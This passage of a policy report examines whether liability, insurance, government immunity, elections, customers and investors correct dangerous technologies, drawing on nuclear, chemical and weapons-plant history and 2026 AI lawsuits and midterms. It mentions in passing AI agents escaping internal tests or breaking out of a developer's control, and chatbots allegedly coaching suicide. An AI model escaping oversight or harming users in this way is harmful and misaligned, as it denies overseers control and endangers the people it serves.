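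Insurers are withdrawing from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that American state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, explain that insurers have no long record of losses from which to set prices, and that the losses from one disaster could exceed any insurer's capital. They suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive high yearly payments but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could initially cover $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 0.05% of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster.

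Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy $60 million of private insurance, the most then available, and promised up to $500 million of public money if an accident cost more. Victims could claim nothing from the owner beyond these sums. Today the owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion.

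A cap like this makes compensation more certain but weakens the incentive to be careful. If a law capped the $50 billion developer's liability at $16 billion, its expected annual loss would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.16 billion. Weil opposes the model for AI because nobody yet knows how to make AI safe at any level of capability, whereas engineers know how to run reactors safely, so regulators can require it.

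The shared payments are a better idea to borrow. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies jointly cover damages that one of them couldn't pay, with riskier companies paying larger shares. Each company would then have a financial reason to object when a rival is reckless.

In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out that insurance probably won't work without liability. An organisation that can't lose a lawsuit has little to insure against, and governments are often in that position.

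### Sovereign immunity

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state without its consent. The American government gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees. The Act rules out punitive damages, and the Supreme Court held in 1972 that it doesn't permit strict liability either. Both of Weil's main tools would therefore be unavailable against a government laboratory. The Act also excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in foreign countries.

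The Federal Tort Claims Act's most important exception protects "discretionary functions". Since *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), judges have asked whether an official had a choice, and whether it was the sort of choice that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost or military need. If both are true, the government is immune even if the official chose carelessly.

Suppose a federal rule bans the use of any model that hasn't passed a particular test, and an official skips the test. Victims could sue because the rule left the official no choice. If the rule asks only for "appropriate" testing, the exception would probably protect the government. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to keep their safety rules vague, although specific rules are easier for inspectors to enforce.

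### Fallout from the Nevada bomb tests

Between 1951 and 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. Fallout drifted over towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona, while officials assured residents they were safe. In 1979 nearly 1,200 people sued the federal government in *Allen v. United States* over cancers and deaths they blamed on the fallout.

Judge Bruce Jenkins heard 24 sample cases. In May 1984 he ruled that the government had negligently failed to monitor the fallout and warn people about it, and he awarded about $2.7 million in ten of the cases. An appeals court overturned the ruling in April 1987, holding that decisions about how to run the tests and what to tell the public were discretionary functions. In January 1988 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

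Congress provided the compensation that the courts had refused. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of October 1990, it apologised to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers. Workers at the test site could receive $75,000 and uranium miners $100,000. By the time the programme lapsed in June 2024, it had paid about $2.6 billion to some 40,000 people. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payment for people downwind to $100,000 and added New Mexico to the areas covered, 80 years after the first atomic bomb test took place there.

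The law was generous in not requiring claimants to prove negligence, or that fallout rather than something else had caused their cancer. Many would have failed to prove this in a case against a company, and a bankrupt company couldn't have paid 40,000 people. But compensation came 39 years after the first Nevada test and 27 years after a treaty had ended such tests in the atmosphere, so it did nothing to correct the mistake. Taxpayers funded the compensation, and the agency responsible no longer existed.

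### AI lawsuits and laws in late 2026

Most prominent injury lawsuits against AI developers concern harm to users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Reti and Weil note that seven families brought similar cases against AI developers that November. A federal judge had already let a case over another teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company that declared bankruptcy in October 2026.

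On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to commit suicide (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children and wants industry-wide rules. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

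States can put far more pressure on a company than a single family can. Levy notes that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. But consumer protection law mainly covers what a company told its customers and how it treated them, so it suits a misled parent better than someone injured by a model they never used. The states' suits do also mention "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

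Lawsuits can lead a company to change its product before a court decides the case. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, although publicity may have mattered as much as the legal risk. No jury had yet heard the case when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Legislators have proposed both wider and narrower liability:

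| Law or bill | Stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for defective software, including AI; courts can presume a defect if proof is too difficult |
| **California AB 316** | In force since January 2026 | Stops defendants arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously |
| **California SB 243** | In force since January 2026 | Lets people sue if a companion chatbot's operator breaks safety rules and injures them |
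| **AI LEAD Act** | US Senate bill, September 2025 | Would let victims sue developers in federal court over defective AI products |
| **RISE Act** | US Senate bill, June 2025 | Would protect developers that publish technical details when professionals, such as doctors, use their models |

The European law makes the largest change, but it covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service. It probably would not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test, so victims would have to prove negligence under national law.

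### Developers under defence contracts

A private developer can gain some of the protection the state has by working for the state. The main precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, drowned after his helicopter crashed at sea in 1983. His father argued that the manufacturer had designed the escape hatch badly, because it opened outwards against the water pressure.

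The Supreme Court ruled that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment matched them. The supplier must also have warned the government of any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. This gives an AI company a reason to report known faults to the Pentagon, but not to look for others. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court based this defence on the discretionary function exception.

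In April 2026 the Court limited this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* In 2016 a Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan and badly injured a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army blamed Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. Almost ten years after the attack, the justices voted six to three to let Hencely's lawsuit proceed, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised that failure.

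No court has applied these rules to a frontier model. If the Pentagon bought an ordinary commercial model and it failed unexpectedly, the developer would probably have a weak defence, since no official had specified the faulty behaviour. But if the Pentagon ordered the developer to remove a safeguard that required human approval of targets, and the model then selected the wrong people, the developer could reply that it had followed instructions, and the government could claim immunity for combat and policy decisions. The victims might have nobody to sue. A supplier that accepted the military's terms could therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that insisted on its own safeguards and made a mistake in designing them.

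Other laws could widen the protection. The Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, shields companies from some claims over actions they take to obey its orders. A 1958 law lets the government promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work.

Congress has dealt with a similar problem at nuclear weapons plants, which contractors run for the Energy Department. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the department covers those contractors' liability for a nuclear accident, up to a cap, so victims can claim compensation without overcoming the government's immunity. Since 1988 the department has also been able to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, even when nobody has been hurt.

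## Whether voters and customers punish risk before a disaster

Lawsuits and compensation mostly come after an injury. Elections and lost sales could work sooner, because people can vote against a government or cancel a subscription without proving harm. Supporters of state control rely on voters to correct officials, and defenders of private developers rely on customers to correct companies. Both arguments depend on people reacting to risk before it causes harm.

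### Rational ignorance

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs explained why sensible people may choose to know little about politics, a choice economists call rational ignorance. Suppose, using invented figures, that better AI policy would be worth $10,000 to a voter whose vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of voting for the right candidate is then a tenth of a cent, which doesn't justify an evening of reading about model evaluations.

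Customers seem better placed than voters, because a company gets the model it chooses. But customers mostly check for harms they would suffer themselves, such as leaks of confidential files. One customer's decision to buy elsewhere wouldn't keep a dangerous model off the market, so customers have almost as much reason as voters to stay ignorant about catastrophic risk.

### Disaster relief and disaster preparation

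Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a government for reducing danger in advance. They combined data on election results, federal spending and disaster damage for nearly all of the 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

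Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. If a county's relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness was nevertheless very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49 million of damage within one election cycle, or more than $7 for each dollar spent. When they included later years and allowed for interest and for the projects wearing out, each dollar was worth about $15. These figures are averages, and the next dollar would have achieved less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

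Federal spending followed the votes. The amounts below are per person over the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars, and leave out firefighting grants that were mostly about terrorism:

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| **1988** | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| **1992** | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| **1996** | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| **2000** | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| **2004** | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Short-sightedness may not be the main reason voters ignored preparedness spending, despite the study's title. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term, and counting only spending in the year before an election gave similar results. The type of spending mattered more, since relief won votes when it went directly to individuals but not when it paid for collective work such as clearing debris. The estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals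 was too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

This is discouraging for AI safety. A government that makes models safer protects everyone slightly, but it gives nobody a direct payment, and nobody can identify the disaster it prevented.

### In defence of voters

Other political scientists think voters can do well without knowing much. V. O. Key argued in 1966 that voters act responsibly, often rewarding or punishing a government for its record. Page and Shapiro argued in 1992 that the public as a whole responds sensibly to events even if many individuals have muddled opinions. Such judgments work best when people can see the events, and they usually can't see a fault in an unreleased model.

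Arthur Lupia gave the defence a more practical form in 1994 by studying Californians who had voted on five complicated ballot measures about car insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures voted much like people who had studied the details if they knew which one the insurance industry wanted. A voter who can't judge an AI bill could similarly ask who is paying for the advertisements.

Politicians may also underestimate voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found more support for preparedness than legislators typically assume. This study and Healy and Malhotra's results can both be right, because people may favour flood walls when someone raises the subject but hear nothing about them during a campaign. In that case candidates are partly at fault, and one who campaigned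 on AI safety might find more support than expected.

### Share prices after industrial accidents

Investors have more reason than voters to study risk, because they lose their own money if they misjudge it. Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies, which compare a company's share price after an event with the price expected from movements in the wider market.

*How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. About half killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic substances. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value over the following two days. Each casualty was associated with a loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a loss of $1 billion.

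These results suggest that investors mostly reacted to harm already done. Owners' losses rose with the number of casualties, yet an explosion in an empty building can reveal the same poor maintenance as one that kills ten people. If investors had been pricing the danger from poor maintenance, those two explosions should have cost their owners similar amounts.

The loss may also be too small to persuade companies to invest in safety. For a company worth $50 billion, 1.3% is $650 million. A safety programme that removed a 1% annual chance of an explosion would save shareholders an expected $6.5 million a year, so they would lose money if it cost $10 million a year. *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna, 2010) reports a larger loss of roughly 12% six months after similar accidents, which would make the programme worth $60 million a year. But much else can move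 a share price in six months, and Laguna still asked whether such losses give managers enough reason to invest in safety.

*Chemical industry disasters and the sectoral transmission of financial market contagion*, by Corbet, Larkin and McMullan, describes the theory that stock markets regulate safety by marking down companies that have accidents, and looks at how the effects spread to similar firms. Those firms are a better test of how investors respond to newly revealed risk, because they haven't hurt anyone. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A 1994 study by Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found that the shares of 47 other chemical companies also fell after the leak, and that companies that had already disclosed more about their environmental risks lost less. Investors apparently expected stricter regulation for the whole industry.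 Investors can therefore punish risk at a company that has caused no disaster, but in this case they did so only after a disaster elsewhere.

Even after a disaster, investors may not punish a company for the risk of another. Boeing's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day of the Lion Air crash in October 2018. They closed at a record high on 1 March 2019, nine days before the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

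### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Americans were worried about AI before any catastrophe. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies.

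Worry about a danger doesn't necessarily decide how people vote. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in the congressional elections on 3 November, but more cited corruption, living costs or the war.

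The AI industry was divided over what it wanted from Congress. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that these groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

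The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation.

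Both networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. In South Carolina, two super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Voters could use the industry's support for a candidate as information, as Lupia's research would predict.

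Democrats won both houses of Congress, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records strongly in favour of AI. But Republicans in Congress supported data centres on average, so a bad year for the party would have unseated many such members whatever voters thought of AI. Sataua and Stan also found that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including some supported by the pro-safeguards network, which suggests that voters were rejecting Republicans more than endorsing AI safety.

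Local ballot measures show voters' views on the issue more clearly, because people could vote on them without choosing a party. There were 41 on data centres, most of them proposing bans, pauses or tighter planning rules. Opponents of data centres won 39, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), or 40 by Stan's count. Reason says voters' main worry was that data centres would raise electricity prices. Voters can therefore act against a cost before it arrives if they expect to pay it themselves. But rejecting a data centre does not check whether a model is safe, and the developer may build in another town.

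Party loyalty also makes votes a weaker signal of concern about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Newsweek rated the two parties' legislators as far apart on data centres but close on AI safety, so voters worried about dangerous models often could not clearly express that concern by choosing between parties.

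The election may still improve oversight indirectly. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, explains that the new congressional majorities can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. They could use those powers to ask how the Pentagon tests its AI, although voters elected them largely over living costs and did not specifically ask for this.

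### Customers, investors and staff in 2026

Customers reacted to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic much faster than voters could. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI agreed to take Anthropic's place, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often that day as the day before. Within days Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance.

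This was a quick correction, but the motive was probably more political than technical. Neither company's models had become more likely to escape human control that weekend. The people who switched were objecting to surveillance, autonomous weapons or the Trump administration, and it is impossible to tell which from app deletions. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, was more specific when she resigned in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She objected to how people would use the models, whereas Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, objected to the danger of building them.

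Customers may leave a careful company as readily as a careless one if its caution gets in their way. The American government, the most powerful customer in the dispute, punished Anthropic for keeping a safeguard. Hegseth's ban also gave some corporate customers a reason to leave that was unrelated to safety, since it put their military contracts at risk.

Losing the Pentagon as a customer did little visible damage to Anthropic's sales. Its revenue for July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing of 2 November. The Pentagon contract had been worth at most $200 million, or just over 1% of that quarter's revenue. Sales had grown by about 144% in the previous quarter, the first full one after the dispute. Some of the new customers may have admired Anthropic's stand, but many probably just wanted a better model, and we can't tell from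 revenue how many there were of each.

Growth slowed to about 47% in the July to September quarter. Very fast growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so the slowdown isn't good evidence that customers were reacting to that summer's safety incidents. Investors also kept backing OpenAI after its own bad publicity. At the end of March it closed a funding round of $122 billion, $12 billion more than it had announced a month earlier.

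OpenAI's agent break-ins are a better test than the Pentagon deal of whether customers leave over safety, because they exposed a weakness in the company's control over its models and had little to do with party politics. But published figures don't show how many customers left because of them. The clearest reactions to danger itself came from employees such as Coxon, who understood the technology and quit over its risks. A company can usually replace one researcher, so such resignations warn outsiders more than they hurt the company.

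### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, is an example of a company that failed. It was once worth more than $1 billion. In February 2024 a 14-year-old user, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself, and his mother sued the company that October. Other families also sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025 and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

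The company's other problems included the loss of its founders, who left for Google in August 2024 in a deal that also gave Google a licence to its technology. But even if the lawsuits were what drove Character.AI out of business, that happened more than two and a half years after Setzer's death. Users and investors had not forced it to close while the danger was only a possibility.

Character.AI's platform kept running after the company failed. In early December, subject to court approval, a buyer won it at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of the company's peak value. Character.AI says the service will continue and users' data will move with it, except for under-18s' accounts and data. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

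Excluding children's accounts should reduce the risk to children if the new owner can tell who is a child. Vulnerable adults will still be able to use the service. The buyer will be liable for any future harm it causes, but American bankruptcy courts usually let a buyer take a failed company's assets free of most old claims. Families with claims against Character.AI would then have to seek payment from what remains of the bankrupt company. The company's failure punished its old owners and warned other developers, but it didn't make anyone redesign the product.

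This problem would be more serious if a frontier developer went bankrupt. Its models would be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might have no safety team. The American government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but it has no general power to check whether a domestic buyer can run a dangerous model safely. It does have that power over nuclear reactors, since an owner can't transfer an operating licence without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent.

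## How states and companies have handled other dangerous technologies

American reactors have changed owners many times under that rule, and towns and companies run power plants, hospitals and waterworks under the same laws, so researchers can compare different owners of the same hazard. Famous disasters are weaker evidence for comparing owners, but they show how long a known fault can go uncorrected and who finally made the operator act.

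### Public and private operators under the same laws

In 2015 the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how often public agencies and companies broke two American environmental laws. Under the Clean Air Act they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act they studied 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Public agencies owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The researchers allowed for differences in size, past violations, local incomes and several other factors. They found these gaps:

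| | Public operators compared with companies | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaking clean air rules** | 9% more likely | Yes |
| **Serious or persistent air violations** | 20% more likely | Yes |
| **Drinking water health violations** | 14% more | Yes |
| **Failures to test water or report results** | 29% more | Yes |
| **Any sanction for an air violation** | 1% less likely | No |
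| **A fine for an air violation** | 20% less likely | Yes |
| **Formal action for a water violation** | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences are small. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to break air pollution rules in a given year. A public water utility had about one extra health violation every 50 years, and one extra failure to test or report every five or six years.

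Failures to test or report are the most relevant to correcting mistakes, because they affect the first two stages of the feedback loop. A missed water sample is usually the manager's fault, whereas a health violation may come from a dirty river the manager doesn't control. The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public operators is weaker, because only the gap in fines is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

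Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gaps exist because public agencies find it harder than companies to obey the law and have less to lose by breaking it. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, because its rivals have to buy the same equipment, but the head of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Fining a public agency takes money from the taxpayers the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't close the only waterworks in town or, in the researchers' example, the US Navy. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power producer, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

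Part of the gap may come from a shortage of money, which a grant could fix without a change of owner. Public hospitals and utilities may also serve places that no company wants to serve, which makes their job harder. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against reading the study as a simple case for privatisation, which can make operators less accountable. The gap in air violations was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers added every other type of large air polluter.

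An earlier survey, *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001), found that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act. That figure is weaker evidence about the effect of ownership than it seems, because local governments run most of the country's large sewage works. Davies and Probst also complained that the government's pollution data were too poor for a full comparison.

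Most of the public operators in these studies belong to towns and counties, so they are a poor model for a national AI laboratory. Lack of money is one reason public agencies break rules, and a national laboratory probably wouldn't have that problem. But it would have far more powerful political allies than a water utility, and regulators would find it even harder to shut down. There are also no agreed limits for frontier models equivalent to those for lead in drinking water.

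### Reactors sold to competitive firms

From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged prices set by officials, while the new owners sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. It found that the reactors that were sold became safer, with fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, fewer of the sudden power changes that indicate a malfunction, and less radiation exposure for workers. They also produced more electricity, so the safety improvements did not come from running the reactors less.

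Her explanation is that an owner who depends on sales loses a lot of profit each day of an unplanned shutdown, because a reactor costs little to run once built. The old utilities had a weaker reason to avoid shutdowns, since their regulated prices covered their costs anyway.

The size of the improvement is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) answered their criticisms in *Comment*. It is doubtful whether the sales made reactors safer, though they probably didn't make them less safe.

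This is evidence about competition rather than state ownership, since private investors owned most of the reactors both before and after the sales. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated both groups under the same safety rules. In a summary of the study, Hausman (2014) says that the incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She adds that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe and that owners don't bear its full cost. She also says that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

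No American regulator can take a frontier model out of service after a near miss, so its developer can go on selling it. If a regulator gained that power, careful developers would lose less revenue than careless ones, and competition might start to favour safety, as it may have done with nuclear reactors.

### The weapons plants and leaded petrol

Radioactive iodine and lead both harmed people who couldn't see or smell them. The US government released the iodine in secret, while companies sold the lead openly in gasoline.

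The US government built the Hanford plant in Washington State to make plutonium for bombs, and contractors ran it. From late 1944 its workers dissolved used uranium fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine into the air. The iodine settled on grass, got into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk. By early 1946 Hanford's own health scientists had measured iodine on nearby vegetation and set a limit for how much edible plants could carry. Managers then let the fuel cool for longer before dissolving it, and later added filters. By the early 1950s they had greatly reduced the releases.

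This was a real correction, and it took only about five years. But nobody told the neighbours, who could have stopped drinking the milk and later asked doctors to check their thyroids. Outsiders also had no chance to object in December 1949, when the operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a military experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The Three Mile Island accident released fewer than 20 curies. Residents learned of the releases in February 1986, when campaigners and journalists got the Energy Department to publish 19,000 pages of old records. In May 1989 the department agreed with Washington State and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to clean up the site.

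The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs. In September 1957, a fire destroyed the filters of a plutonium building and let some plutonium escape. Officials told the public very little. After a larger fire in May 1969, two scientists from outside the plant tested the soil around it, and in 1970 they reported plutonium beyond the fence. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that most of it had come from leaking waste drums rather than the fire. That was probably correct, but it meant the plant had another serious leak that the neighbours hadn't known about.

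The Energy Department, which owned the plant, was also hard to police because the NRC had no authority over weapons plants. Until a federal judge ruled against it in 1984, the department maintained that the main hazardous waste law didn't apply to its weapons plants. Two years later it admitted in an internal memo that some of the waste facilities at Rocky Flats were illegal. On 6 June 1989, FBI and EPA agents got into the plant by arranging a meeting about the threat of sabotage, then raided it. Plutonium work stopped that November and never resumed. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

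The raid shows that one part of a government can correct another. But it came 32 years after the first fire, and it required police with a search warrant because ordinary inspectors had failed. States couldn't fine federal plants under the hazardous waste law until Congress changed it in October 1992, which fits Konisky and Teodoro's account of why public operators are hard to punish. In 2001 Davies and Probst still considered the former weapons sites the worst hazardous waste problem in the country.

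The weapons plants are the closest of these cases to a secret national AI project. They had a foreign rival, urgent deadlines, private contractors and a legal power to keep outsiders away. The main difference is that most of the plutonium stayed near the plants, where workers could eventually remove it, whereas nobody could recover every copy of a stolen model.

Leaded petrol involved no military secrecy, but the mistake took even longer to correct. In December 1921 a General Motors researcher discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. The following March, Pierre du Pont, who then headed the company, described the compound in a letter as very poisonous. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers who made the additive in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions, and newspapers across the country reported the deaths.

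The companies suspended sales in May 1925 while the surgeon general, the government's chief public health officer, appointed a committee. The committee studied the additive for about seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It asked the government to keep studying the effects of long exposure, but Congress didn't pay for this, so the industry funded most of the research for the next 40 years. The leading expert, Robert Kehoe, worked for the additive's makers and maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless.

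In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had measured lead in rocks and seawater, argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Health was only part of the reason the United States began to restrict lead in petrol. Carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits, and lead ruins the converters. The EPA set its first limits on lead in petrol in late 1973, and the final American ban for road vehicles took effect in January 1996. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and 1991.

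Customers never forced companies to take lead out of petrol, because a driver who bought unleaded would have had a worse engine and still breathed everyone else's lead. State ownership didn't guarantee a faster change either. Algeria, where a state company supplied the petrol, was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, and did so until July 2021.

Like the lead industry, frontier AI companies pay for much of the research into whether their products are safe, which makes Kehoe's career a useful warning. But lead did its damage over decades, and the government could still prevent most future harm when it finally acted. With a dangerous AI model, it might have less than a tenth of that time.

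### Sverdlovsk and Bhopal

The 1979 Soviet anthrax release and the 1984 Indian gas leak were sudden, and each killed people living near a plant whose staff had warned of danger.

The Soviet army made anthrax for weapons at Compound 19, a base in the city of Sverdlovsk. Workers there had complained about spores in the air, clogged filters and missed maintenance, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026). At the start of April 1979, somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and didn't replace it. The machines ran for several hours before anyone noticed, and the wind carried spores over a nearby ceramics factory. At least 68 people died.

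Senior officers at the base learned of the accident but at first didn't tell the city's officials, which delayed the response and made it dangerous. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* (Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues, 2023) reports that local officials ordered a clean-up that stirred settled spores back into the air and infected more people. The KGB, the Soviet security service, destroyed most of the hospital records.

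A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany printed the first brief report of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in October 1979. The treaty banning biological weapons gave the Soviet government a strong reason to keep to its false story that infected meat was the cause. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists requests from 1983 for the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to visit the city, and a refusal in May 1986. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, and Meselson found it plausible. He changed his mind after Russia let him visit in June 1992. Autopsy samples showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and a map of where they had been on the day of the release matched the wind direction.

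After the accident, the army acted mostly to protect its weapons programme. It moved production to Stepnogorsk, a remote town in Kazakhstan, where scientists developed a strain three times as lethal. Anthrax had also leaked into the sewers of Kirov in 1953, and three years later a scientist found a more virulent strain in a local rodent. According to Nikolakakis and colleagues, the army ordered that strain to be cultivated as a weapon. These cases show that an institution can learn a lot from its accidents without making anyone safer.

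Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that Soviet leaders were still debating the cover-up in the last years of the Cold War. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, banned the programme in April 1992 and publicly acknowledged the accident's true cause that May.

Outsiders knew about the danger at Bhopal before the disaster. The pesticide plant belonged to an Indian company that was 50.9% owned by the American firm Union Carbide. Indian public institutions owned part of the rest, so the state had money in a plant it also inspected. A worker died after a leak of phosgene gas in December 1981. In May 1982 a team of Union Carbide's American engineers listed dozens of hazards. That September a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, began publishing warnings that the plant could destroy the city. In December a state minister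 told legislators there was nothing to fear.

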